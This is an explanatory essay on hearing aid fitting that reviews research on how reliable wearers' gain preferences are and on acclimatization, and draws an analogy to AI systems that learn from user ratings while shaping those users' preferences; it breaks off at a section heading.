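# Learning what users want when their preferences shift as they adapt to the system: the case of hearing aid fitting

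## Hearing aids, amplification and the problem of a changing preference

A hearing aid is an amplifier that a person with hearing loss wears in or behind the ear. An audiologist, the clinician who tests hearing and sets up the device, adjusts it partly by formula and partly by asking the wearer what sounds best. Asking is harder, because the wearer's answers vary from day to day, depend on the aid's setting at the time, and may change over months as the wearer gets used to amplified sound. The same difficulty arises for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from its users' ratings and choices, whenever using the system changes what those users want. Audiologists have worked on their version of the problem for decades, with the advantage that they can express a wearer's preferences in physical units.

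### Hearing loss and amplification

Hearing aids mostly treat hearing loss that arises in the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns vibration into nerve signals. Chronic hearing loss of this kind had no medical cure when Hoppe and Hesse (2017) reviewed the field in *Hearing aids*, and amplification remains the usual treatment. In older people, the loss usually starts at high frequencies, where consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy.

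Sound level is measured in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit. An increase of 10 dB multiplies the power of a sound by ten and makes it seem roughly twice as loud to someone with normal hearing. Gain is how much a hearing aid amplifies sound, also in decibels, so an aid with 20 dB of gain turns a 50 dB sound into a 70 dB one.

Making every sound louder doesn't work for everyone with hearing loss, because a damaged cochlea raises the level at which a sound becomes audible far more than the level at which it becomes unpleasant. Palmer (2012), in *Siemens Expert Series*, a seminar series sponsored by a hearing aid manufacturer, explains that sounds seem to jump from inaudible to too loud because the two levels are so close.

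Ruth, an invented example, is 70 and has never had a hearing aid. At 4,000 hertz, a high frequency that matters for consonants, she hears nothing softer than 60 dB and dislikes anything above 100 dB. That gives her a range of 40 dB, compared with around 100 dB for a person with normal hearing. An aid that amplified loud sounds as much as soft ones would soon hurt her, so hers has to amplify soft sounds more. If it adds 25 dB to a 50 dB sound and only 10 dB to an 80 dB sound, a 30 dB span of incoming levels becomes a 15 dB span, from 75 to 90. Engineers call this compression, and the ratio here is 2 to 1. The "gain" of a modern aid is therefore a table of numbers, one for each combination of frequency band and input level. If Ruth complains that her aid sounds tinny, the problem could lie in any of several entries.

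### The steps of a fitting

Ruth's fitting starts with a hearing test. She sits in a quiet booth while the audiologist plays pure tones and notes the softest one she can hear at each frequency. These are her thresholds, and a chart of them is her audiogram. The audiologist types the thresholds into the manufacturer's software and picks a formula, which computes a prescribed gain, or target, for each frequency and input level. Some formulas belong to manufacturers, but the best known public ones come from the National Acoustic Laboratories (NAL) in Australia, which released NAL-NL1 in 1999, NAL-NL2 in 2011 and NAL-NL3 in 2025.

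How does anyone compute the right gain from an audiogram? Keidser and Dillon (2012), in *Siemens Expert Series*, described how they and their colleagues derived NAL-NL2. They began with speech at a given level and an arbitrary set of gains, and used a model to predict how much of the amplified speech a person with a given audiogram would understand. The heart of the model is the speech intelligibility index:

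SII = Σ Aᵢ Iᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the proportion of the speech in frequency band i that the person can hear, and Iᵢ is the importance of that band for understanding speech. An index of 0.3 means roughly that 30% of the useful information gets through. The full model also lowers the index when speech is very loud and accounts for a badly damaged cochlea extracting less information from the sounds it detects. A computer then adjusted the gains step by step to raise the predicted intelligibility.

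On its own, this procedure would have turned everything up. A second calculation therefore ran alongside it, estimating how loud the amplified speech would seem to the wearer and cutting the overall gain whenever that loudness exceeded what a person with normal hearing would experience. Keidser and Dillon compare the loudness limit to a child's pocket money in a sweet shop, because the total is fixed and should go to the frequencies that improve intelligibility most. The team repeated the calculation for many audiograms and speech levels, then trained a neural network on the results so that clinical software could produce a target for any new patient.

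The next step is to check that the aid delivers the target. The fitting software can show a curve that lies exactly on it, but the German review *Hearing aid provision and quality assurance* stresses that this curve is a calculation. Real ears differ, and plugging the ear canal also removes the open ear's natural resonance, which varies a good deal between people. The audiologist therefore slides a thin probe microphone into the canal beside the aid, plays speech, measures the level near the eardrum and corrects the gain. *Perspective*, Mueller's review of this procedure, holds that no other method can confirm that a fitting meets its target.

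So far Ruth has only reported whether she heard a tone. Now the audiologist asks her how things sound. She says that paper rustles too sharply and that her own voice booms, and the audiologist turns those words into changes in gain. This stage, called fine-tuning, usually continues at a second or third visit, and a lot goes wrong during it. The wearer has to describe a sound and then hope that the change matches the preference, as Perry, Nelson and Van Tasell (2019) put it in *Listener Factors Explain Little Variability in Self-Adjusted Hearing Aid Gain*. Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues (2021), in *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound*, argue that people are much more systematic when they choose between two sounds than when they describe the one they want. The researchers work for the manufacturer Widex and its parent group, and Widex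 sells a phone app that runs on such choices, but anyone who has tried to put a sound into words knows that it is difficult.

### Why the formula does not settle the matter

A formula based on hearing thresholds prescribes much the same gain for two people with the same thresholds. Pang, Kitterick and Edwards, of NAL, acknowledge that the older formulas relied on population averages, and that people with similar audiograms can differ widely in how much loudness they tolerate and how they cope with noise.

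Preferred gain, the gain a wearer chooses, differs widely from person to person. Balling and colleagues cite a summary of 189 adult wearers in which it varied by about 15 dB, a factor of about thirty in sound power, even with the most extreme cases left out. The true range may be wider, since people can only choose what the controls offer. Perry and colleagues point out that in one earlier study the controls covered just 16 dB and many listeners reached the ends of the range. When they gave listeners controls with a much wider range, the choices spanned about 40 dB. Some listeners chose 10 to 15 dB more than their audiologist had given them, and others chose 20 to 25 dB less.

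Perry and colleagues tested whether age, gender, hearing thresholds, experience with hearing aids, tolerance of noise and the acoustics of the outer ear could predict how far people's preferred gain departed from NAL-NL2. These factors explained no more than a tenth of the variation. Adding them to a formula would therefore do little to predict Ruth's preferred gain, and an audiologist will have to learn it from her.

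The prescription also reflects wearers' preferences, though, and a wearer's comments can reflect more than taste. After NAL-NL1 came out, clinicians reported that many clients would not accept so much gain. Keidser and Dillon looked at the settings that 187 adults had ended up with, and NAL-NL2 accordingly prescribes 3 dB less overall. It also gives women 2 dB less than men. First-time wearers with moderate or greater losses get less than experienced ones, but researchers dispute the evidence for this. So Ruth's target already includes the preferences that earlier wearers had at whatever stage of getting used to their aids they had reached.

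To develop NAL-NL3, NAL applied machine learning to millions of past fittings. GN (2026), a Danish manufacturer, announced in March that its fitting software was the first to include the new formula. Since NAL-NL2 was the most widely used formula in the world, many of those past fittings presumably began from it. If a wearer's initial settings affect the settings they end up with, some of NAL-NL2's influence will have passed into NAL-NL3 through wearers who got used to the older formula.

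### Four reasons why one wearer gives two answers

Suppose Ruth settles on a treble gain 6 dB below the prescribed level on the day of her fitting. Three months later the audiologist repeats the exercise, and Ruth settles on 2 dB below. What has changed?

Nothing may have changed between Ruth's two visits. On either day she might have chosen a setting anywhere between 1 and 7 dB below the target, and her two choices may fall at opposite ends of her usual range. This would be preference noise, which is variation in a person's answers when neither the options nor the person has changed. Careful repetition and averaging will reduce it.

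The two sessions may also have started from different gain settings. Palmer says that manufacturers' default settings generally give too little amplification. If the first session started from such a default, Ruth would have turned the treble up and stopped as soon as speech was clear enough. If the second started from the full prescribed gain, she would have turned it down and stopped as soon as the sharpness went away. Someone who is content with anything between 6 and 2 dB below target will stop at 6 dB below if they start lower, and at 2 dB below if they start higher. Averaging doesn't remove this bias if every session starts from the same setting, because every answer is biased in the same way. Researchers use the term path dependence when the end result depends on where a process began or on the order of events. It may also be unclear whether the starting gain changed what Ruth wanted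 or only what she reported.

Ruth lost her hearing over many years, and *Do new hearing aid users prefer less low-frequency, high-frequency, or overall gain* describes the common intuition that people like her have become accustomed to a quieter world. On the first day, the hum of the refrigerator bothers her. Clinicians often tell new wearers that they will get used to such sounds, which could refer to two different changes. Acclimatization is an improvement in performance over weeks or months of use, beyond the effect of practice at the test, so that Ruth makes out more words at the same gain. Gain adaptation is a change in the gain she prefers. She could show either without the other, though a link is plausible, since she has a reason to tolerate treble that helps her follow a conversation. Audiologists disagree about how much gain adaptation occurs.

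The last possibility is that acting on a user's answers shapes the preference being learned. Suppose Ruth has a trainable hearing aid, which records her adjustments and makes them its new default. Her first choice, 6 dB below the prescribed gain, becomes what she hears all day. After three months she is used to it, and when the audiologist asks again, she confirms it. Had the aid stayed at the prescribed gain for those three months, she might have come to prefer 2 dB below it. She would be satisfied either way, and in both cases her answers would look as if her preference had been learned correctly.

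This is induced preference change, a lasting change in what a person prefers that is caused by the system learning the preference. The broader term, preference drift, covers lasting change from any cause, including ageing or a new job in a noisy kitchen. Gain adaptation may or may not be induced. It is induced if Ruth's preference would have moved differently had the system chosen other gains for her. Her answers alone cannot settle this, because she experiences only one sequence of settings. Settling it would require comparable wearers who spent the same months with different gains.

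### The same problem in AI

AI researchers commonly represent what a person wants with a reward function, which gives higher scores to outcomes the person wants more. Ruth's reward function r(g) would score every possible gain setting g. Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants, such as asking them directly, having them choose between two sounds, or inferring it from how they use the volume control. In the simplest model, Ruth picks setting a over setting b when r(a) is greater than r(b), with some random error.

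The Widex app follows this pattern. Balling and colleagues assume that a wearer has an "internal preference function" for a given listening situation, which depends on the gain in the bass, middle and treble, and the app estimates it from a short series of comparisons. The model allows for noise, but it has no term for the starting gain or for what the wearer has been hearing in recent months. Including them would require a function such as r(g; s, h), where r is the wearer's preference, g is the gain in the three bands, s is the starting gain and h is the history of sound the wearer is used to. This function would be difficult to estimate because the system uses r to choose g, and every g it chooses becomes part of h and can therefore change the wearer's preference.

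The same problem arises with a chatbot. A person rates its replies, and the developer or the software adjusts later replies to suit the ratings. The person reads many of these replies and may come to expect their length, tone and opinions, so the chatbot may have helped form the expectations behind the next ratings. In both cases, the learner treats a person's answers as evidence of what they want while changing what they are used to. Ruth's audiologist can at least compare her answers with a speech test, which measures how many words she understands regardless of what she says she likes. Nobody has an equivalent test for many of the things people ask of a chatbot.

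## Laboratory tests of how reliable listeners' preferences are

An audiologist who doubts Ruth's answers could ask her the same question ten times. Audiologists don't have time for this in a clinic, but researchers do it in laboratories. Most of their experiments take an hour or a few visits, which gives the listener little chance to get used to a new sound, so gain adaptation cannot explain much of the difference between one answer and the next. The remaining explanations are preference noise, the starting gain and the listener's expectations.

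### How large a change has to be

Listeners must be able to hear the difference between two settings before they can prefer one. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech*, measured the smallest increase in gain that people with hearing loss could detect in short recorded sentences. An increase of about 2 dB was enough when it applied to all frequencies at once. Listeners needed about 4 dB when it applied only to the bass or the middle frequencies, and 7 dB when it applied only to the treble. One reason these narrower increases are harder to hear is that a frequency band may contain almost no speech energy at a given moment, which leaves the extra gain little to amplify.

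The two researchers then brought back 32 of the same listeners, all experienced with hearing aids, to test which sounds they preferred. Each listener compared a five-word sentence at their usual or prescribed gain with the same sentence after the gain was raised or lowered by 4, 8 or 12 dB in the bass, middle or treble. They made each comparison ten times, answering "better", "worse" or "no different". The researchers used these answers to estimate each listener's preference threshold, the size of change at which the listener would answer "better" or "worse" 55% of the time.

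For increases in gain, the preference thresholds were about 2 dB higher than the detection thresholds. The two did not correlate significantly, so listeners who could detect smaller changes did not reliably have preferences about smaller changes.

An answer counted as reliable if the listener gave it at least seven times out of ten. Random answers would meet this standard about 6% of the time. Listeners answered reliably for 65% of the changes on average, but this includes changes they reliably called "no different", as all 32 did when the treble dropped by 4 dB. Listeners could also have opposite preferences. Half reliably preferred a 12 dB boost to the bass, and a quarter reliably disliked it.

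Listeners' descriptions were much less consistent than their preferences. After each "better" or "worse" response, listeners picked one of six terms, such as "muffled", "hollow" or "tinny", or "none of the above". Agreement between listeners was 0.25 for preferences and 0.01 for descriptions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual listeners described the same change reliably only 46% of the time.

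This is a problem for fine-tuning, because many manufacturers' fitting software has rules that turn such words into gain changes. The rules come from a 2003 survey in which American audiologists took "hollow" as a sign of too much bass. The listeners in the experiment mostly used "hollow" when the bass or middle frequencies had been reduced, so an audiologist following the rule would have made the problem worse. Listeners generally used "tinny" and "sharp" as the audiologists had assumed. The test allowed only one word per judgment, which also made it harder for listeners to describe what they heard.

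### Longer samples of speech

Five words may be too short a sample. *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments* (Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor, 2021) tested this with 29 adults, 26 of whom had taken part in the earlier preference experiment. They listened to an actor reading a Sherlock Holmes story in segments of 2, 4 or 6 seconds. The first segment of each pair had the listener's usual or prescribed gain, and the second continued the story with the gain either changed by 6 or 12 dB in one band or left the same. The table gives the average preference thresholds, with those for the short sentences in the top row.

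| Speech sample | Bass cut | Bass boost | Middle cut | Middle boost | Treble cut | Treble boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 5.3 dB | 5.8 dB | 8.1 dB | 6.4 dB | 11.0 dB | 9.3 dB |
| 2 seconds | 6.0 dB | 5.5 dB | 9.8 dB | 6.0 dB | 12.3 dB | 9.4 dB |
| 4 seconds | 4.7 dB | 3.9 dB | 8.0 dB | 4.7 dB | 12.5 dB | 7.8 dB |
| 6 seconds | 4.7 dB | 3.0 dB | 7.1 dB | 4.2 dB | 11.6 dB | 6.5 dB |

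Longer samples made listeners' preferences more reliable, except with treble cuts, but most of the improvement came between 2 and 4 seconds. The median listener's reliability rose from 67% at 2 seconds to 75% at 4 seconds and then stopped rising. Samples longer than 6 seconds might help a little more, though Whitmer and colleagues doubt it.

When the gain did not change, the listeners still answered "better" or "worse" 16% of the time, compared with 6% when they heard the same sentence twice. They were presumably reacting to variations in the actor's delivery. In a clinic, the usual test sound is the audiologist's own voice, which also varies from one sentence to the next.

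Whitmer and colleagues judge that even the thresholds for 6-second samples are well above the adjustments clinicians commonly make when troubleshooting, particularly in the treble. Suppose Ruth complains that her aid sounds tinny, and the audiologist takes 3 dB off the treble and asks whether that is better. The average listener in the experiment needed a cut of nearly 12 dB to have an opinion. Ruth will probably give an answer anyway, and the audiologist may record it as a preference. The comparison is a little unfair to clinicians, because the participants listened through headphones with one ear and heard changes in only one band at a time. An audiologist who turns the whole aid up or down can expect people to notice smaller steps.

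### Hearing a difference without preferring either sound

In *The effect of the base line response on self-adjustments* (Keidser, Dillon and Convery, 2008), 24 listeners with hearing loss adjusted the bass, treble and overall gain in a laboratory until they liked the sound. They did this in 12 listening situations, from two different starting responses (patterns of gain across frequencies). They repeated the adjustment five times, each time starting from the setting they had just chosen. A listener who knows what they want but tends to stop too early should get closer to it with each round, from either starting response.

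The starting response still biased the settings people chose. The bias was larger at low frequencies and among people whose hearing loss was about the same at all frequencies. Keidser and colleagues concluded that self-adjustment should begin from an appropriately prescribed response. This is sensible advice, but it means the prescription will influence the result.

Half of the listeners (12 people) then compared three responses from the range that people had chosen, two at a time and ten times per pair. Ten of them (83%) could reliably hear the difference between the average settings that the two starting points had led to, but only three (25%) reliably preferred one. These percentages are imprecise because the sample is so small, and three out of 12 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The gap between hearing a difference and having a preference is harder to dismiss,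 because both figures come from the same people.

Ruth can hear a difference between settings a and b even if her reward function scores them equally, so that r(a) = r(b). One may be clearer and the other more comfortable, so that the advantages cancel out. Or she may be equally content with any setting in a certain range. The starting response biased the listeners with reliable preferences least, which fits the second explanation, because the starting point has more influence on a listener who is content with a wide range of settings.

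A listener may also switch criteria, judging by clarity on one trial and by comfort on the next. Her answers will then look random even though she has firm views about both. Walravens, Keidser and Hickson (2020) raise this possibility in *Consistency of Hearing Aid Setting Preference in Simulated Real-World Environments*. They also cite a study by McShefferty and colleagues, who varied how far speech stood out from background noise. Listeners needed an improvement of about 3 dB to call a sentence better, but 6 to 8 dB before they would go to a clinic to get it. A listener may therefore show a real preference in a laboratory test that is too weak for her to act on.

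### Simulated traffic and cafés

Walravens and colleagues tested whether people choose consistently in conditions closer to everyday life, since a trainable hearing aid can only learn from adjustments in the same direction. They seated 52 adults aged 63 to 88, whose hearing ranged from normal to moderately impaired, inside a ring of 16 loudspeakers. The loudspeakers played traffic noise, one person talking near traffic, or two people talking in a café at either of two noise levels. In the harder café condition, the speech was no louder than the noise.

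Participants switched between two settings for as long as they liked and then chose the one they preferred. They could not answer that the two were no different. The settings in a pair differed by 3 or 6 dB in overall gain, by a similar amount in the balance between bass and treble, or in whether the microphones favoured sound from the front. Each comparison came up ten times, and a preference counted as consistent only if the person chose the same setting at least nine times.

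The average participant had a consistent preference in 11 of 19 comparisons, with a range from three to 17. Thirty participants were consistent on at least 80% of the large differences, but only five were consistent on at least 80% of the small ones. Ninety percent of participants had a consistent preference between volumes 3 dB apart in at least one environment, so they could evidently hear changes of that size. But in the same environment, only 54% had a consistent preference when the balance of bass and treble changed by the same amount.

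Consistency also fell as listening became harder, from 78% of comparisons in traffic noise to 38% in the noisier café. People spent about 25 seconds on average on the difficult choices, compared with 15 on the others, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Café noise fluctuates, and a listener who switches settings just as the noise drops may credit the setting with the improvement.

Requiring listeners to choose the same setting nine times out of ten is strict. Someone who favours one setting 80% of the time has a real preference by most standards, but would pass only 38% of the time. When Walravens and colleagues relaxed the criterion to eight out of ten, the average number of consistent preferences rose from 11 to 13, and the pattern across environments stayed the same.

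To find out whether an audiologist could tell in advance who will choose consistently, the researchers measured hearing thresholds, the ability to discriminate sounds, the comfortable range of loudness, working memory, attention and personality. None of these predicted consistency, and hearing aid owners were no more consistent than people without hearing aids. Earlier studies by Keidser and colleagues had linked greater high-frequency hearing loss to more consistent choices, but this larger group did not show that link.

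### The case for repeatable preferences

Other researchers have described listeners as largely consistent. In *Self-Adjusted Amplification Parameters Produce Large Between-Subject Variability and Preserve Speech Intelligibility*, Nelson, Perry and colleagues (2018) gave 30 adults with mild to moderate hearing loss a handheld device that simulated a hearing aid. It had two on-screen wheels, one for loudness and one for the balance between bass and treble. Participants adjusted both wheels until a recorded talker was as clear as possible, in quiet and in restaurant noise at four levels, and they made every adjustment twice.

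The two attempts differed by an average of 5.6 dB at lower frequencies and 6.9 dB at higher ones. About 55% of second attempts came within 5 dB of the first, and 81% came within 10 dB. The correlation between attempts was 0.64, where 1 would mean the first setting predicted the second perfectly. Nelson and colleagues call the differences small and the reliability good. One of the researchers worked for Bose, which supplied the devices, but readers can judge these figures for themselves.

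A difference of 7 dB is small compared with the differences between people, which spanned about 40 dB. It might still matter to Ruth's audiologist, since it is a fivefold difference in power and larger than many fine-tuning adjustments. The correlation also somewhat overstates how consistent the listeners were. It mostly reflects that people who chose a lot of gain once did so again, and it combines bass and treble, so any general tendency to use more gain in the treble would raise it further.

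The starting point may also have contributed to the repeatability. Every trial began from the listener's own NAL-NL2 settings because earlier studies had shown the researchers that the starting point influences the result. This was good practice for comparing listeners' chosen settings with their prescriptions, but it makes repeatability harder to interpret. A listener who always begins at the same place and stops at the first acceptable setting will produce similar answers without having a precise preference.

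Perry and colleagues also report good reliability, but they analysed the same experiment, so their paper is not an independent replication. They cite several earlier groups that reached a similar conclusion, but some of those groups used controls with a narrow range, which limits how far apart two attempts can be. Hornsby and Mueller's listeners, for instance, had a range of only 16 dB and used all of it.

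### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as reliable. In forced choices like those in the simulated café, a listener who finds two settings equally good has to guess, and so can look inconsistent. In Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer's experiment, the same person could answer "no different" every time and count as reliable. With a control wheel, two settings a few decibels apart count as close agreement, even if the listener would have chosen between them at random.

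The number of frequency bands may also affect how reliable preferences appear. Nelson and colleagues gave listeners only two wheels and averaged the resulting gains into two broad bands. Averaging can hide disagreement, because a boost in one band can cancel a cut in its neighbour. Yun, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition*, developed two procedures for finding a listener's preferred gain in each of six bands with a single knob. In computer simulations, both procedures converged on the preferred gains within about 20 trials, but each simulated listener had a true preference. An aid that learned six separate gains from a real wearer could store the noise in each band as if it were preference.

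Background noise makes listeners' preferences less reliable in some studies and more reliable in others. Walravens and colleagues found less consistency in difficult environments. By contrast, *Investigating the Provision and Context of Use of Hearing Aid Listening Programs* describes an earlier study in which 11 experienced wearers chose between programs more consistently in demanding situations. Nelson and colleagues found that people's adjustments were most alike across moderate noise levels, and less so in quiet and in the loudest noise. Perhaps people have a clearer reason to choose in moderate noise, where a bad setting makes them miss words, than in quiet, where they understand nearly all speech, or in loud noise, where they understand almost none.

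The size of the difference between settings best explains why the results seem to conflict. Preference thresholds ran from about 3 to 12 dB, depending on the band and the sample, and repeated self-adjustments differed by 6 or 7 dB on average. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but both suggest that listeners have a preferred region several decibels wide. Preferences will therefore look unstable when an experiment offers two settings inside that region, and stable when it compares people whose regions lie 20 dB apart. A single setting from Ruth is good evidence that she wants much less treble than the formula prescribes, but poor evidence of whether she wants 4 or 6 dB less.

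A speech test does not necessarily narrow the choice of settings. Nelson and colleagues tested 17 of their participants with both the prescribed and the self-adjusted gain. In over 80% of cases, the proportion of words they understood differed by less than ten percentage points between the two. People with mild to moderate hearing loss can follow speech about equally well with many settings that sound quite different.

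In *Variability of self-adjusted gain characteristics*, Kursun, Shola and colleagues (2025) still describe the variability of individual adjustments as a concern and set out to measure it within a single procedure in 20 older adults.

### Expectations and placebo effects

People can also prefer one setting over another that is practically the same. Wu, Dorfler and colleagues (2024), in *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects*, tested whether an elaborate fitting makes hearing aids seem better than a quick one. They recruited 30 adults with at least six months of hearing aid experience, programmed a pair of aids for each person and set those aids aside. Then they staged two fittings with a decoy pair.

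The elaborate fitting took 45 minutes to an hour and included questionnaires, tests of speech in noise and loudness discomfort, probe microphone measurements and fine-tuning. The quick one took about five minutes, and the participant never wore the decoy aids during it. After each fitting, the participant took a break and the audiologist swapped the decoys for the pair set aside earlier. Participants had the two fittings in random order and wore that pair for three weeks after each, with the volume control switched off.

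Measurements in the ear confirmed that amplification was nearly equal in the two periods. The speech intelligibility index, an estimate of how much useful speech gets through, differed by an average of 3 percentage points, about the difference expected from putting the same aids in twice. Wearers rated the aids about equally after the elaborate and the quick fitting, on questionnaires at the end and in short phone surveys during the day.

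Yet when the researchers asked which pair of aids had performed better, 22 of the 30 participants chose one. Fourteen chose the pair from the elaborate fitting and eight the pair from the quick one, a split that could easily be due to chance. They rated their certainty at about 7 out of 10 and mostly cited sound quality. One said that the first fitting "sounded clearer".

Wu and colleagues count all 22 as having experienced a placebo effect, which seems too strong. Any two three-week periods will differ, and someone who went to a noisy wedding during one of them might blame the hearing aids. The researchers would have needed a group that went through the same fitting twice to separate expectation from ordinary variation. The trial does show that experienced wearers can report a fairly confident preference, and give acoustic reasons for it, when the options are acoustically almost identical.

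Wu and colleagues review earlier studies that offer better evidence for the effect of expectation itself. In one trial, wearers reported better results in daily life with aids labelled "digital" than with aids labelled "conventional", although all of the aids were digital and, for some participants, identical. In laboratory studies, listeners preferred aids described as "new" to identically programmed "conventional" ones, and recognised more speech with the "new" aids. Expectation can therefore affect speech tests too, although the trial of "digital" labels found no such effect.

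An audiologist who tells Ruth about an improvement before asking her opinion of it is therefore likely to get a more favourable answer. An app that tells her it has learned her preferences could have the same effect.

### From one afternoon to several months

Most of the people in these experiments had worn hearing aids for a long time, with a median of 9.5 years among the 32 listeners in the preference experiment. Wu and colleagues excluded new wearers because they tend to prefer whichever aids they tried last. If gain adaptation happens mainly in the first months, most of these participants had already adapted.

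Consistent answers within a session also don't show whether a preference will drift over time. Ruth could choose 6 dB below target in all ten trials on the day of her fitting and 2 dB below target in all ten trials three months later, and her preference would look perfectly stable in each session. Inconsistent answers aren't evidence of drift either, because a listener may be indifferent now and remain so for years. And listeners can't tell from a few seconds of speech whether a crisp treble will become tiring by the evening, or whether the hum of a refrigerator will stop being annoying after a month.

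*Trainable Hearing Aids in Practice*, a doctoral thesis by Walravens (2019), compares laboratory measures with what wearers did in daily life. Walravens gave trainable aids to 23 people who had taken part in the consistency experiment. After six weeks, 61% of those who made adjustments had trained their aids to settings different from the prescribed ones. The laboratory measures did not predict who these people would be, but with only 23 participants, Walravens could easily have missed a modest relationship. The trained settings could reflect preferences that wearers brought to the trial or preferences that developed during it. Telling these apart requires testing the same wearers repeatedly over months of use.

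## What changes when new users are followed for months

Ruth may get used to her hearing aids in two ways, and each needs its own measurement. Repeating a speech test over months at the same gain can reveal acclimatization, a change in how well she performs. Letting her choose the gain at each visit can reveal gain adaptation, a change in the gain she prefers. In the late 1990s, according to Hearing Review (2015), some manufacturers added steps for new wearers to their fitting software and called them "gain adaptation" or "acclimatization" steps. This blurred the distinction, because "acclimatization" had originally described a change in performance.

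### Four people with one hearing aid each

The idea of acclimatization goes back to an experiment in Glasgow, which Gatehouse reported in 1990 in *Acclimatisation and auditory deprivation as explanations for changes in speech identification abilities* and published in full in 1992. Gatehouse chose four people whose hearing loss was the same in both ears and fitted one ear of each, picked at random, with an aid that amplified treble more than bass. They took a speech test before the fitting and nine more times over the next 12 weeks. In each test they heard words in background noise and picked each word from four that sounded alike.

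Most of the testing used headphones, which let Gatehouse separate the effect of the aid's added loudness from that of its extra treble. Gatehouse tested each ear with speech at an ordinary level and at the higher level the aid would produce, with and without the extra treble at each level. In the fitted ear, scores rose for speech that was both loud and rich in treble, as it was through the aid, and fell for ordinary speech without amplification. The other ear did not improve in any of the four conditions. Practice at the test should have helped both ears, so it cannot explain the rise.

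The extra treble gave no advantage over equally loud speech without it before the fitting, but gave a clear advantage after 6 to 12 weeks. Gatehouse concluded that audiologists might not be able to choose validly between frequency responses until the wearer has acclimatized, and he questioned the short comparisons they used to select hearing aids. If he is right, Ruth's audiologist could carefully test two settings on the day of the fitting, find that she understands speech equally well with both, and choose the one that will work less well for her three months later.

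The experiment had only four participants, whom Gatehouse had picked for being reliable and motivated. The growth in benefit was statistically significant for three of them. Benefit means the score with amplification minus the score without it, and part of the growth came from a fall in the fitted ear's score without amplification. The experiment did not test whether the participants had come to like the extra treble.

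### Twenty-five controlled studies

In *Auditory acclimatization in new adult hearing aid users* (2025), Wentzel, Swanepoel and colleagues reviewed three decades of research. They found 43 studies and excluded 18 that had no comparison group. Eighteen of the remaining 25 measured speech recognition. Ten of these found acclimatization and seven did not. In the other study, new wearers processed sentences about 30% faster after 24 weeks but could not follow speech in any more noise than before.

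Chance alone would rarely produce ten positive results out of 18, but the count is rough. The ten include Gatehouse's study of four listeners and an experiment in which Dawes and Munro followed 35 new wearers for a month. As a group, those new wearers improved no more than experienced ones. Only a subgroup with moderate losses who wore their aids for at least six hours a day did better, by about 3 dB. One of the seven negative studies tested people only without their hearing aids, so it could not have detected an improvement in how well they heard with the aids.

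To give a rough idea of the size of the effect, the table shows the results Wentzel and colleagues report for four of the positive studies: Cox and colleagues, Horwitz and Turner, Munro and Lutman, and Wright and Gagné.

| Researchers | New wearers | Period | Change in new wearers | Change in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | 22 | 12 weeks | Benefit in noise rose from about 4 to 8 percentage points | None in 5 experienced wearers |
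| Horwitz and Turner | 13 | 18 weeks | Benefit rose from 7 to 14 points at a fixed gain | From 10 to 9 points in 13 experienced wearers |
| Munro and Lutman | 16 | 12 weeks | Aided scores rose by 1.0 to 3.6 points | Scores fell by about 2 points in the other ear |
| Wright and Gagné | 32 | 4 weeks | Followed speech in about 2 dB more noise | None in 15 experienced wearers |

An improvement of 4 to 7 points means a few more words in every hundred. The 2 dB that Wright and Gagné measured is less than the 3 dB that McShefferty's listeners needed before they called a sentence better. Wentzel and colleagues describe the improvements as mostly modest and say they occur mainly in the first 4 to 12 weeks.

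Munro and Lutman found the largest improvement for loud speech and the smallest for soft speech. Gatehouse's earlier work suggests a reason. A hearing aid raises soft speech to levels that already reach the wearer's ear in ordinary conversation, but it raises loud speech to levels that have rarely reached that ear since the hearing loss began, so the wearer has more to learn. Dawes and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 2014 and did not find it.

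Wentzel and colleagues could not combine the results into an average because too few studies reported the necessary statistics. They rated four of the 25 studies good, 20 fair and one poor. Researchers had calculated beforehand how many participants they needed in only eight of the studies, so some of the negative studies may have been too small to detect an effect of a few points.

### Why new wearers need a comparison group

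People usually do better on a test the second time they take it. Dawes and colleagues therefore recruited 17 experienced hearing aid wearers alongside 32 new ones, half of whom received one aid and half two. The experienced wearers had presumably acclimatized years earlier, so any improvement in their scores over the same period would come from something else, such as practice.

Everyone took a test of words in noise at the start and again 12 weeks later. The new wearers' scores rose by up to 4 percentage points, about as much as the benefit in Cox and colleagues' study. But they gained no more than the experienced wearers, whose scores also rose. Without the experienced wearers for comparison, the experiment would have looked like another confirmation of acclimatization. Cox and colleagues' comparison group had only five people.

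Some studies are still published without a control group. *Hearing aid fitting*, a study of the first year of hearing aid use, reports that speech perception improved in 24 people between a test before the fitting and later tests at 6 and 12 months. All 24 received hearing aids, so practice with the test could account for some of the improvement. The first test also came before they had any amplification, so some of the improvement could come from being able to hear more of the speech.

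Experienced wearers are also an imperfect comparison group, because many have probably taken speech tests before and so have less to gain from practice than new wearers. Even if only the new wearers improve, some of their improvement may therefore come from practice rather than acclimatization.

Dawes and colleagues also asked their participants how much their hearing had changed in everyday situations. New wearers with one aid reported an average improvement of 26 points, and those with two aids reported 21. Experienced wearers reported no change. The new wearers' reports barely correlated with their test scores (0.00 to 0.10). They may have noticed a change that the word test did not detect, become more comfortable with the aids, or reported improvement because they expected it. A system that learned only from such reports would rate its settings as increasingly effective, even though the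 wearers' understanding of speech improved no more than practice would explain.

Self-reports are just as mixed. Of the eight studies that Wentzel and colleagues found, three showed acclimatization, three showed it on some questionnaires but not others, and two did not show it. Wearers tended to report improvement when asked about overall benefit, but generally not when asked about satisfaction or particular situations. Brain responses to sound changed in four of seven studies, in one case within two weeks. However, a stronger brain response doesn't establish that the wearer understands more or indicate how much gain she wants.

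### Do new wearers come to want more gain?

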